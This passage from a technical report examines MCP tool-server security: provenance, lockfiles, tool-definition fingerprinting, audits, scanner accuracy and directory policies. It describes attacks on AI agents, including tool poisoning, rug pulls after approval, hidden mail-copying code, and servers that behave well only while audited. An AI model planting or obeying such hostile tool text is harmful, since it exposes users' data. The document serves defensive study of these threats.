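Provenance connects a package to its source code. SLSA, a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades provenance in levels. Build level 1 requires a statement of how the package was built, but anyone who controls the build could forge it. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the statement. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys inaccessible to the project's build steps, so that the project's developer can't easily forge the statement.

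The connection between a package and its advertised source matters because the two can differ. OX Security found an entry in the official MCP Registry whose package was clean but whose linked GitHub repository contained malicious code. Someone who scanned only the package would have missed it. In *postmark-mcp*, ReversingLabs flagged that package's release for not declaring a source repository. A host that required provenance from Postmark's repository would have rejected the release.

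Provenance does not show that the source is safe or that its owner wrote it. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised npm release that stole cloud credentials despite having valid provenance. The system that links a package to its build service can also have flaws. Adebayo (2026) reports one in npm's trusted publishing in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. The 1,500 figure refers to exposed packages, not packages that attackers took over.

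#### Software bills of materials

When a researcher reports a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs for that component. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs compulsory for many products. But SBOMs reveal little about hostile changes to a program's own code. The declared dependencies of postmark-mcp were five ordinary packages, and none of them was responsible for the copied mail. ReversingLabs found malware in the release but recorded no known vulnerabilities.

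A hijacked official package can have an equally normal list. In November 2026 an attacker released two versions of Microsoft's `agent-framework` package that stole credentials each time Python started. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that both still depended on Microsoft's genuine core package, so the framework worked as usual. A lockfile that pinned the last clean release, 1.26.0, would have kept the malicious versions out.

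An SBOM also has no entry for the text a server sends to the model. If the mailbox server's publisher rewrites the description of `send_message`, the list of components stays the same.

### The mailbox server on the user's machine

Suppose an employer installs version 2.3.0 of the local mailbox server for its staff. It makes a lockfile with the hash of every package and has each computer install from that file. It checks that the signature belongs to the publisher's build job, and reads the provenance to see which commit (a saved state of the source code) went into the release. It stores the SBOM so that it can search for flawed components later. After the initial setup, software does each step in a few seconds.

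The publisher then releases version 2.3.1 with a BCC line like the one in postmark-mcp. Computers on the old lockfile are unaffected. If the employer considers the update, it will find that the new release has a valid signature, a log entry, correct provenance and an SBOM with the same components as before. These checks prove that the publisher made this release from this source, and they lead a reviewer to the changed line, but a person or program still has to read that line.

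The employer can make that easier by keeping its own store of approved versions. In comments to Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends this and blocking outbound connections to addresses that aren't on an approved list. Such a block would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the server sent the copies through Postmark's own service, which it had to contact anyway.

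### The mailbox server on the publisher's machine

A user of the remote version has only the server's address, such as `https://mail.example.com/mcp`, and its responses. The publisher can replace the code behind the address at any time. The user installs nothing, so no lockfile pins the code, and the server can report the same version number after a change.

The publisher could still provide a signature, provenance and an SBOM for the release it claims to run. All three could be correct for that release even if the server runs different software. This is the main gap in applying supply-chain practices to tool servers.

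The official registry doesn't record a change if a publisher alters only the code or tool definitions behind a server's remote address. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 registered servers, but it could compare only descriptions, package names and remote addresses because the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions.

*ProbeID* (2026) tested tools on 16 servers by sending them the same probe requests over 77 days. In all ten rounds from day 22 onward, responses from the same seven tools had drifted from the originals, although no recorded version number had changed. This doesn't prove that the code changed, since the data behind a tool may have changed instead, but it does make an unchanged version number poor evidence of unchanged behaviour. In a separate experiment with rug pulls across 16 tasks, a verification step based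 on such probes reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

#### Attestation of remote code

Some processors support remote attestation, which gives a client evidence of what a remote computer is running. When the computer starts a protected program, the processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The client checks the signature, compares the hash with one the publisher has made public, and only then sends data.

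Apple uses remote attestation at scale in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too large for its devices. Apple records the permitted software in a public transparency log, and a device sends a request only to machines that prove they run software from the log. A mailbox server could work the same way on rented cloud hardware, but hosts would need a way to check its proof. The changes listed for the July 2026 revision of MCP do not include a standard way to send this proof.

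Attestation can also miss changes that matter particularly for tool servers, because the hash covers the program as it started. A program can load its tool descriptions from a database later, so the publisher could rewrite the text for the model while the attested hash stayed the same. The processor also cannot show what the mail provider, or any other service the program contacts, does with the data.

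An employer that needs more certainty today could ask the publisher for the server as a package and run it on its own machines. The local checks would then apply, but the employer would have to update the server itself.

### Fingerprinting a tool definition

The text a server sends to the model is easier to check than its code, because the host receives all of it. Fogel advises hosts to record a fingerprint of each tool definition when the user approves a server, and to ask for approval again if a fingerprint changes.

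A host shouldn't hash the definition exactly as it arrives. Two copies with the same meaning may list their fields in a different order or use different spacing, and would then produce different hashes. The host first normalises the definition. It sorts the field names alphabetically and removes the spacing between fields, but leaves the text inside quotation marks untouched, since an attacker could hide instructions there. For `send_message`, the result is one continuous line, broken here for reading:

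```json
{"description":"Send an email from the user's account. Use only after
the user has asked for a message to go out.","inputSchema":{"properties":
{"body":{"type":"string"},"subject":{"type":"string"},"to":{"type":
"string"}},"required":["to","body"],"type":"object"},"name":"send_message"}
```

If the definition has a title, annotations or an output schema, these belong in the hash as well. The host calculates

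h = SHA-256(normalised definition)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and stores h with the server's address, the tool's name and the full text. The hash is enough to detect a change, but the host needs the old text to show the user what changed. Each time the server sends its tool list, the host repeats the calculation. In the table below, A and B stand for two different hashes.

| Event | New hash | What the host does |
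|---|---|---|
| The user approves `send_message` | A | Stores the hash and the text |
| The server sends the same fields in a different order | A | Continues |
| The publisher adds "Always copy archive@example.net" to the description | B | Withholds the tool, shows the new sentence and asks the user |
| The publisher adds a `bcc` field to the input schema | B | Withholds the tool, shows the new field and asks the user |
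| The publisher adds a BCC line to the code and leaves the definition alone | A | Continues, and the publisher receives copies of the mail |

The last row is the postmark-mcp case. A fingerprint would have detected the WhatsApp demonstration on the second launch and the changed tool list of `productivity-suite` after the third call. `productivity-suite` also put hostile text in its prompt templates, so the host would have to compare those and the server's instructions too.

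*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists five forms of change after approval. A definition fingerprint and a lockfile detect different forms.

| Change after approval | Definition fingerprint | Lockfile with hashes, for a local server |
|---|---|---|
| New text in a tool definition | Catches it | Misses it if the approved code already contained or downloads the new text |
| Traffic redirected to an attacker's server | Misses it if the text stays the same | Prevents it if the address is part of the code |
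| A backdoor behind the same definition | Misses it | Prevents it until the user updates |
| A malicious dependency | Misses it | Prevents it until the user updates |
| Many small changes that add up | Flags each change in the text, but the user must recognise the pattern | Prevents changes in the code until the user updates |

Legitimate changes will also trigger the comparison. If a publisher corrects a spelling mistake, the host has to interrupt the user or judge the change harmless itself. A description that includes today's date would trigger it every day. It is unknown how often users would see such prompts. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days, but it notes that neither it nor earlier work measured how often to rescan live tools.

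According to the same study, auditors with many servers to watch will miss too many later changes if they mainly recheck servers that have changed before. The study proposes tying each audit result to the exact text the auditor read, so that the result lapses when the text changes, and also rechecking all servers periodically.

### Signed definitions and change notices

A fingerprint shows that a definition changed but not who changed it. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that the publisher sign each definition and give it a version number. Any change, including one to the permissions the tool needs, would require a new signed version. The publisher can also include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool. The client rejects a definition with an invalid signature. If the version number is the one the user approved, the client checks that the definition is still the same. If the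 number is new, the client asks the user for approval again.

Signing would help most when someone else takes over a server's address. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that over 2% of 5,095 server hostnames no longer led anywhere and some were for sale. A buyer could pass a registry's ownership check and answer requests from old users, but could not sign with the former publisher's key.

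ETDI offers little more protection against a dishonest publisher than an ordinary fingerprint does. The publisher can sign a malicious tool definition, and ETDI's hash covers the description of the underlying service, not its code. The client also needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to which publisher.

MCP servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes. Under the July 2026 revision, a client opts in by opening a `subscriptions/listen` stream and asking for `toolsListChanged` notices. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, each tool list must include `ttlMs`, a suggested time in milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh (3,600,000 is one hour), and `cacheScope`, which controls whether shared systems may store the list. Servers should return their tools in a consistent order, which makes the lists easier to compare.

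Change notices and suggested lifetimes are meant to keep lists current and save traffic, not to protect users. The server decides whether to send a notice and what lifetime to suggest. The `productivity-suite` code announced support for change notices, which can prompt a client to fetch the altered instructions sooner. A host should therefore compare fingerprints every time it receives a list, with or without a notice.

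Caching could also mislead an auditor. If the mailbox server's tool list can be cached for a day, one employee's assistant may still be using yesterday's definitions when the auditor fetches today's. The auditor would need the host's stored copy to know which text that employee's model received.

### Servers that are malicious from the start

Every method of detecting harmful changes needs a harmless version to compare against. Between July and October 2026, OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an assistant loads. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% were malicious in their first observed version, but it doesn't say what the 82% is a share of. The other percentages it reports call for the same caution.

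| Reported result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning | MCP servers that OX Security flagged |
| 16% ran code during installation or import | MCP servers that OX Security flagged |
| 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 0% ran code during installation or import | Agent skills, apparently flagged ones |
| 44% contained instructions to send data out | Agent skills, apparently flagged ones |
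| 70% had a source owner that OX Security could identify, against 93% of npm packages | MCP servers; whether all or only flagged ones is not stated |
| 67% ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled | MCP servers; whether all or only flagged ones is not stated |
| 82% were malicious in their first observed version | Not stated; malicious MCP servers are the most plausible reading |

The 82% can't sensibly refer to all MCP servers, because then most of them would be malicious. The magazine also doesn't say how many servers OX Security flagged, so we can't use the 22% to estimate how common tool poisoning is among all servers. OX Security sells security products and benefits if the problem looks large.

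If the 82% does refer to malicious servers, at most 18% of them had a harmless version to compare with. Change detection would not have flagged the rest, because their users would have stored the fingerprint of an already hostile server. However, a server may have been published well before it was "first observed". One that turned malicious in May would count in the 82% if OX Security first looked at it in July.

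A lockfile has the same limitation. In June 2026 a security database listed an npm package that impersonated the official Postgres MCP server and ran its own code during installation (OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026)). A user who locked that package would have installed the same malicious files every time.

Servers that turn malicious later are the smaller group, but they may still do disproportionate harm because they already have users who trust them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Users might detect such a change by comparing versions. If a server is malicious from the first day, they depend on what somebody finds in its code, definitions or behaviour before approving it.

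### The version rows of a disclosure record

The mailbox server's publisher could add these entries to its disclosure record. Most concern the local version. In the row on remote deployment, the publisher would acknowledge that an outsider can confirm little.

| Entry | The mailbox server's statement | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Current release | 2.3.0, with the hash of the package file | Calculate the hash of the installed file |
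| Dependencies | A lockfile with the hash of every package, and the command that installs from it | Install twice, some days apart, and compare the package lists |
| Source and build | The repository, the commit and signed provenance at SLSA build level 3 | Verify the provenance, and read the changes since the last reviewed commit |
| Components | An SBOM for this release | Compare it with the packages on a test machine |
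| Definition history | The hash of every past definition, with its date and the reason for the change | Compare the history with fingerprints that hosts or auditors stored |
| Remote deployment | The time of the last deployment and the hash of the deployed software; no attestation | Inspect the publisher's systems with its cooperation; responses alone can't confirm it |
| Notice of changes | 14 days before a change in the data that the server reads, keeps or sends, except for urgent security fixes | Compare the notices with the source code and the definition history |

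## Testing whether a server does what it says

An employer that has checked the hash and provenance of the mailbox server's version 2.3.0 knows which code it installed, but not whether that code keeps copies of staff mail. An auditor can check for this by reading the code (static analysis) or by running the server in an isolated environment and recording what it does (dynamic testing). The auditor can also have a language model compare each tool's description with its code.

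| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The source code and its dependencies; for a remote server, the publisher's cooperation | Settings and data that exist only while the server runs, and code that it downloads later |
| Running the server | The software or its address, a test account and, for a local server, control of its network | Behaviour that no test triggers, and the inner workings of a remote server |
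| Comparing description and code | Both texts for every tool | Harmful behaviour that the description admits, and code that the auditor's software didn't collect |

Static analysis programs such as CodeQL and Semgrep search code for risky patterns, like a tool argument that ends up in an operating system command. They can find a line that copies mail only on Sundays, which a test on a Tuesday would miss. But they often can't tell whether an attacker could reach a risky line.

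Zhang and colleagues built a sandbox for testing agents, but its design could also be used for dynamic testing of servers. It runs ten real MCP servers, including one for email, in a container. An interceptor records the web requests that the servers send, and the operator can reset the container after a destructive test. Many of the servers still need real accounts with outside services, which someone has to set up and fill with realistic data.

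### Descriptions that don't match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tried the model-assisted method on thousands of real tools. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who studied security guidance in tool descriptions.) They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the model can read about the tool, meaning its name, description and input schema, and C is the code that runs. A tool is inconsistent if

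Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

where Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. Under the first condition, the claimed function differs from the actual one ("mismatched functionality"). Under the second, the tool has effects that its description doesn't mention ("undeclared side effects"). A tool that has fewer effects than it declares passes the second condition.

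The study divides these two types into seven subtypes. The examples below apply them to the mailbox server.

| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared | `search_messages` also searches the user's cloud files |
| Mismatched functionality | Overclaimed | The description promises to search attachments, but the code searches only subject lines |
| Mismatched functionality | Misclaimed | `read_message` deletes the message |
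| Mismatched functionality | Ambiguous | The description says only "handles mail" |
| Undeclared side effects | Resource overconsumption | `search_messages` downloads the whole mailbox before each search |
| Undeclared side effects | State mutation | `read_message` marks the message as read |
| Undeclared side effects | Data leakage | `search_messages` sends the search words to an analytics company |

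#### How the checker works

The team's program, DCIChecker, analyzes a server's source code without running the server. It finds each tool and collects the function that runs it, along with the project's own helper functions up to three calls away. It also lists sensitive operations, such as web requests and reads of environment variables.

A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) then answers two separate prompts about the same material, one asking whether the description is consistent with the code and the other asking whether it is inconsistent. If the answers differ, even if only on the subtype, a third prompt has the model weigh both sets of reasons and decide.

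The researchers use opposite prompts because models' answers tend to follow the wording of the question. On 400 real tools, the prompt about consistency found only 47.2% of the inconsistent ones. The prompt about inconsistency found all of them, but 21.2% of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97.5%, with 4% false alarms. It was weakest on vague descriptions, finding 26 of 40 in a separate set of artificial examples.

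The 97.5% is probably too high for ordinary use because the researchers hand-checked equal numbers of tools from each group, 200 that DCIChecker had called consistent and 200 that it had called inconsistent. Five of the "consistent" tools (2.5%) were actually inconsistent. But in the full collection, DCIChecker called about eight times as many tools consistent as inconsistent. If the same 2.5% error rate applies there, DCIChecker missed about 380 tools and found roughly 83% of the inconsistent ones. This estimate rests on only five errors, but an evenly split sample will understate the share of inconsistent tools missed whenever most tools are consistent.

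#### What it found

The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers listed on several marketplaces. Of these, 2,170 had no description. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the tools with descriptions and 9.93% of all tools. Correcting for false positives and false negatives would raise the 11.2% to about 13%. At least one tool was flagged on 775 servers (35%).

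Overclaiming was the most common subtype, with 35.4% of cases. Many developers apparently describe features they plan to build. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools. These matter more to someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox, but overclaiming can also be dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. For example, one tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange is described as asking the user for approval, but its code submits the order directly.

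Other cases involve private data. A tool described as converting PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service. Another, described as repeating a message, also returns the server's secret key, which then enters the model's context. In a milder case, a tool for saving generated code also changes the file's permissions.

Shi, Zhang and their team report that many of these mismatches arise without an attacker. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools make up about 8% of the sample but account for 60% of the mismatches, so an auditor who finds one false description should check the server's other tools closely.

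### Testing servers on the open internet

Source code doesn't show how an operator has configured a running server. In July 2026 Nicolás Padilla, an independent security researcher, tested live servers for *Exposed by Design*. His program collected addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of website certificates, package registries, MCP directories and services that scan the internet. It sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept those that gave a valid answer.

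Over four runs, Padilla confirmed 640 servers this way. The scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 in May. His testing program, Corvus, ran its full set of tests on 414 of the 640. The others rejected the test messages, gave malformed answers or had gone offline.

| Category | What Corvus looked for | Servers with a finding, out of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Hostile text in definitions, or definitions that change | 47 |
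| Insufficient access control | Privileged tools that callers can use without permission | No separate count |
| Prompt injection through results | Results that carry instructions to the model | 22 |
| Resource manipulation | Access to internal network addresses, or to files outside the permitted area | 29 for addresses, 24 for files and other resources |
| Schema bypass | Acceptance of input that the server should reject | 31 for tool input, 52 for malformed protocol messages |
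| Command injection | Tool arguments that run as commands or database queries | 38 |
| Sensitive data exposure | Keys and tokens in results or error messages | 18 |
| Authentication deficiencies | Missing or weak sign-in | 380 |
| Denial of service | Ways to overload the server | Not tested |
| Supply chain | Risky dependencies and chains of tools | 14 |

The 380 servers (91.8%) are those without OAuth. Some of them used an API key or a fixed token, which is weaker but still blocks some unauthorised callers. Padilla also left out servers that answered his first message with an authentication error, so the sample favoured servers that accept callers without credentials. In his largest run, which is a better measure of open access, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools to callers with no credential.

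Corvus gives each finding a confidence score, and Padilla checked the high-scoring ones by hand. He filed 68 security advisories, of which 19 were public when he wrote the paper. One concerned a document server that passed search text straight into a database query, so a caller could make the server return records that didn't match the search. In another case, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch an internal cloud address, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable one. The delay is indirect evidence of access, because a connection that times out is also slow, though Padilla treats it as proof. He hasn't measured how often Corvus raises false alarms or misses flaws, and nobody else repeated his manual checks.

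#### Testing without the operator's permission

The operators had not invited these tests. To limit the risk, Padilla skipped denial-of-service attacks, opened at most three connections at a time to shared hosting platforms, and used only harmless commands. He reported flaws privately, with a 90-day embargo before publication. According to the paper, he didn't read or keep any data from the database query.

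These precautions reduce the danger but can't remove it, because an outsider doesn't know what a tool will do. Someone who tested `send_message` on a live mailbox server might send a real email from a stranger's account. The danger is greater because a description that sounds harmless may be wrong, as Shi, Zhang and their team found. But 68 flaws might have stayed unreported if Padilla had waited for invitations. An auditor who works for the publisher or an employer can use a test account, and so doesn't have to choose between risking harm and leaving flaws unreported.

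### Why published rates disagree

Studies have found security problems in anywhere from about 1% to more than 90% of tool servers. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) reported the highest code-based figure in *MCP-in-SoS*, using static analysis of popular Python projects.

| Source | Sample | What counts as a problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars | At least one weakness of any kind | 86.0% |
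| Li and Gao | Servers linked from four registries | A flaw in code connected to a tool | 1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the registry |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 servers from the official registry | A high-severity pattern in the code | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction |
| Shi and colleagues | 2,214 Python servers | At least one tool that doesn't match its description | 35.0% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | No OAuth | 91.8% |

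Differences between the samples can raise or lower the rates. Popular projects are often larger, and more code gives a scanner more chances to find something. *Same Name, Different Server* read at most 40 files per project, so it may have missed flaws in large ones. Li and Gao's code analysis covered only the four of their six registries that mainly link to GitHub. It found 833 vulnerable servers from 31,058 extractions. Li and Gao call these extractions tools but calculate their server rates from them, so the denominator isn't clear.

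How a study defines a flawed server matters even more. Nearly a third of the findings by Kumar and colleagues are missing authorization checks. A missing check is serious on a remote server, but a local server that talks only to the host that launched it may not need one. Li and Gao count a server only if the flaw is connected to one of its tools, so they exclude flaws in unused or unrelated code.

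Kumar and his co-authors also place 65.9% of the servers with weaknesses in their "High" or "Very High" risk bands. These bands are relative, because the formula gives the lowest-scoring project 0 and the highest-scoring one 100, then divides the range into five equal parts. The share of servers in each band could therefore stay about the same even if every project fixed half its flaws.

#### Counting false alarms

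False alarms can also inflate the reported share of servers with problems, and few studies measure how many alarms are real. *Same Name, Different Server* checked 294 alarms by hand and found that 56% were correct. Accuracy was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version but only 17% for command injection. Weighting each class of alarm by its accuracy lowered the share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

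Li and Gao found four false alarms when they checked 41 servers, an accuracy of about 90%. They counted a flaw as real if a tool's argument reached a dangerous operation without validation. Another study counted every case its single reviewer couldn't decide as a false alarm. Kumar and his co-authors report no false-alarm rate. They used a language model to draft 54 of their search queries, then refined the queries until they ran stably and without errors, but this doesn't show that the matches are real weaknesses.

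Security companies that scan servers with their own products benefit from reporting high numbers, and readers usually can't see how many of the alarms were false. Academics who test their own tools have a milder version of the same problem. A reported rate is much more useful with details of the sample, the definition used and the result of a hand check by someone else.

### How often scanners are wrong

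Several companies offer scanners that they say automate this testing. Independent tests are scarce, and most comparisons come from researchers with a detector of their own. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), for example, tested Cisco's MCP scanner on about 1,900 agent sessions, some involving tampered servers. The scanner used only its built-in text patterns, without its optional language model, and read only the tool lists. It therefore missed reworded instructions and changes confined to the code.

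*VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports much better results for its own tool, which combines code analysis with test runs. By its figures, Cisco's scanner and MCPSafetyScanner each missed at least 63.8% of the vulnerable servers. The paper attributes some of the Cisco scanner's false alarms to the model labeling powerful but legitimate tools as unsafe when it reads only their descriptions. However, the test covers the kind of flaw that VIPER-MCP was built to find.

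*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) is a more neutral test that compared three existing scanners on the same set of agent skills. Skills are not tool servers, so the results are only a rough guide.

| Scanner | Target | Share caught | False alarms on harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, text patterns only | Tampered MCP servers | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| VIPER-MCP, tested by its authors | Vulnerable MCP servers | 92.3% | 0% |
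| Cisco, local behavioural analysis | Malicious skills | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify, offline | Malicious skills | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector, static | Malicious skills | 0% | 0.55% |

In the top row, the scanner flagged harmless cases slightly more often than tampered ones, so an alarm was not evidence of tampering. SkillFortify did worse, raising false alarms on half the harmless skills.

Running several scanners isn't enough either. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skill listings and found that the scanners disagreed on 38%. In a weighted sample that people then reviewed, about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged should have been flagged.

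Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious servers are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 servers are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag nine malicious servers and about 50 harmless ones, and someone will have to examine all of them.

The best scanner depends on who will check its alarms. In *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark on ordinary software, the scanner Kolega.Dev found 80.9% of the flaws, but only 38.8% of its alarms were real. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 49.8% of the flaws, and 78.5% of its alarms were real. Each ranked first under a different scoring formula. An auditor with one small mailbox server can check every alarm and should prefer the scanner that finds more flaws.

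### An audit of the mailbox server

Suppose an employer commissions an audit of the local mailbox server, version 2.3.0. The auditor creates a test mailbox with 200 invented messages, some containing unusual phrases, and runs the server in a sandbox that records its network requests. Because the traffic is encrypted, the auditor first configures the server to accept a test certificate, which lets the interceptor read each request. The auditor also reads the code and has a model compare it with the three descriptions. The results below are invented.

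| The publisher's claim | The test | Possible result | What the auditor could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool deletes mail | Search the code for delete requests, and compare the mailbox before and after using every tool | No delete requests and no missing messages | "The code contains no request to delete mail. The token would permit one." |
| `read_message` changes nothing | Read 20 unread messages and compare their status | All 20 now count as read | "The read-only hint is false. The tool marks messages as read." |
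| `send_message` writes only to the address in `to` | Send 50 messages and read the recipient fields in the recorded requests | No extra recipients | "The server added no recipients in 50 tests, and the auditor found no code that would add any." |
| The server contacts only the mail provider | Log all connections, including after deliberate errors | A failed search sends the search words to an error-reporting company | "The server sends search words to a third party. The publisher had not disclosed this." |
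| The server keeps no copies | Search the sandbox's files for the unusual phrases, and read the code that writes files | None found | "The auditor found no copies on the test machine. The audit did not cover the mail provider's systems." |

The recipient test would have exposed postmark-mcp, because the recorded request would have contained the extra recipient.

Shi, Zhang and their team would call marking messages as read an undeclared change of state. An employee who uses the unread list as a to-do list could miss a message that only the assistant had opened. The publisher could correct the hint or change the code.

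For the remote version, the auditor could still compare the mailbox before and after each call and check which recipients received the test messages. But without access to the publisher's systems, the auditor could report only that the publisher claims to keep no copies and that nobody has verified this.

### Servers that behave differently during a test

A malicious publisher can write a server that behaves well until the audit ends. Corvus checks for changed tool definitions by requesting the tool list again after 30 seconds or one tool call, so it could miss a server like `productivity-suite`, which became malicious after the third call.

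More test calls help if the bad behaviour is random. If a server copies each message with probability p, the chance of catching it at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a server copies one message in a hundred, an auditor who sends 50 test messages has a 39% chance of detecting it, and would need to send 299 to reach 95%. But these odds don't apply if the server waits for a certain date or a certain employer's domain, because tests that don't meet that condition will never trigger the copying.

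Reading a local server's code can reveal a condition that makes it behave differently during an audit. For a remote server, the auditor can make the test look like ordinary use, for example by using an account with a realistic history and repeating the test unannounced some weeks later. The publisher may still recognise the auditor without the auditor knowing.

### New versions and neighbouring tools

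An audit covers only one version of a server. In *Same Name, Different Server*, 51.1% of the servers with more than one version changed their advertised description, packages or remote address between versions. The share with relevant changes is probably higher, because the comparison couldn't include tool definitions. After an update to the mailbox server, the auditor could review just the changed lines and repeat the tests, which should cost much less than a new audit.

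The result can also depend on which other servers the user has connected. Li and Gao connected the coding assistant Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. The model chose the tool from one server, but Cursor called the tool from whichever server was listed first in its configuration file. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue. An employee using such a host might approve sending a message through an audited mailbox server, only for another server to send it.

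An audit of either server alone could have missed this. An auditor hired by the publisher can't test every combination, because even ten servers allow 1,023 selections. The employer knows which servers its staff use, so it is better placed to test that set.

### Who pays the auditor

The publisher is the most obvious party to pay for an audit, since it has the code and benefits from a good result. But it can choose a lenient auditor, limit the audit to the safest parts of the server or keep a bad report private. Financial audits have a similar conflict of interest, because the audited company normally pays its auditor.

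An employer that pays for its own audit has a much stronger interest in an honest answer, but it may lack access to a remote server's code. If a hundred employers each commission the same audit, they pay for the same work a hundred times. They could share the cost and the report, although some would probably wait for others to pay. A volunteer who publishes a free mailbox server can't be expected to pay for an audit, so requiring paid audits would push such servers out of workplaces, whatever their quality.

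A company that sells a scanner has another conflict of interest when it also acts as auditor. It has little reason to report that its scanner misses most attacks, and it may recommend its own product as the remedy. Its findings can still be correct. When a finding comes with the exact test, other people can repeat it, so it matters less who paid for the audit. For example, anyone with a test mailbox can repeat the test in which 20 messages were marked as read. A finding that something is absent deserves more caution because it depends on how hard the auditor looked.

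The mailbox server's disclosure record could therefore include the following entries on testing.

| Entry | The mailbox server's statement | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | 2.3.0, local version, with the package's hash | Compare the hash with the installed package |
| Auditor | The name, the date and any products that the auditor sells | Ask the auditor |
| Payment | An employer paid a fixed fee and chose the auditor | Ask the employer |
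| Methods | Code reading, sandbox tests and a model-assisted comparison, with the tools and versions used | Repeat the published tests |
| Open findings | Reading marks messages as read; failed searches go to an error-reporting company | Repeat both tests on the current version |
| Not tested | The remote version, and use beside other servers | Compare with the auditor's full report |
| Right to publish | The auditor may publish the full report without the publisher's consent | Read the audit contract |
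| Expiry | The result lapses when the package or a tool definition changes | Compare the current hashes with those in the report |

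## Review and labelling by directories and app stores

Most people who connect an agent to a mailbox server will never commission an audit of it. They rely on the directory that lists the server, which can check it once for everyone who finds it there. App stores have reviewed apps this way since 2008, so their record gives some idea of what such checks achieve.

Apple and Google require each developer to register, prove their identity and pay a fee. Their stores review apps before listing them, and also review updates. The developer fills in a privacy label stating what data the app collects and why, which the store shows on the app's page. Apple introduced its labels in December 2020, and Google's version, the Data safety section, followed in 2022. If an app proves harmful, the store can remove the listing and in some cases disable the copies on users' phones.

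### What the directories require

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moderation policy, maintainers of the official MCP Registry remove only illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. Spam includes one server submitted under several names, or a server that only returns marketing copy. Servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security vulnerabilities can stay. The policy advises anyone who uses the registry's data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

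Suppose a researcher finds that a listed mailbox server copies mail to its publisher. She reports it in an issue on the registry's GitHub page, and a maintainer sets the server's status to "deleted". The entry's metadata normally stays available, so marketplaces that copy the registry can see the new status and remove the server from their own lists. According to the Model Context Protocol registry page, marketplaces are expected to fetch new data about once an hour, but each one decides whether to act on it. The procedure does not warn users who have already installed the server.

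In its launch post, the Model Context Protocol project invited people to report servers that impersonate legitimate services, but its moderation policy doesn't list impersonation as a reason for removal. A working copy of a well-known mailbox server might therefore stay listed, as long as it contained no malware and infringed no copyright.

The companies that make assistants ask for much more. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's app directory to outside developers in December 2025. The apps run on MCP servers, and OpenAI's submission guidelines required publishers to use several features that are optional in the protocol. Publishers had to set the read-only, destructive and open-world hints correctly, and OpenAI named wrong or missing hints as a common cause of rejection. The guidelines also banned tool descriptions that disparage other apps or encourage the model to prefer one app over another.

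Anthropic's 2025 directory policy had similar rules on annotations and descriptions. It also prohibited servers from collecting conversation data they did not need, even for logging, and from directing Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere.

| Point | Official MCP Registry (May 2026) | OpenAI's app directory (December 2025) | Anthropic's connector directory (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Control of a GitHub account or domain | Verified person or organisation | Verified contact details, and control of the addresses that the server connects to |
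| Required annotations | None | Read-only, destructive and open-world hints | Title, and read-only or destructive hints where they apply |
| Privacy policy | Not required | Required, with the data collected, purposes, recipients and user controls | Required if the server collects user data or connects to a remote service |
| Testing | Left to package registries and marketplaces | Automated scans or manual review, using a demo account from the publisher | Test account with sample data, and at least three example prompts |
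| Review after a change | None | New submission to add or change a tool | Publisher must maintain the server and fix problems in reasonable time |
| Removal and appeal | For the reasons in the moderation policy; appeal through a public GitHub issue | At any time, without notice; an appeal may be possible | Anthropic decides on removal |

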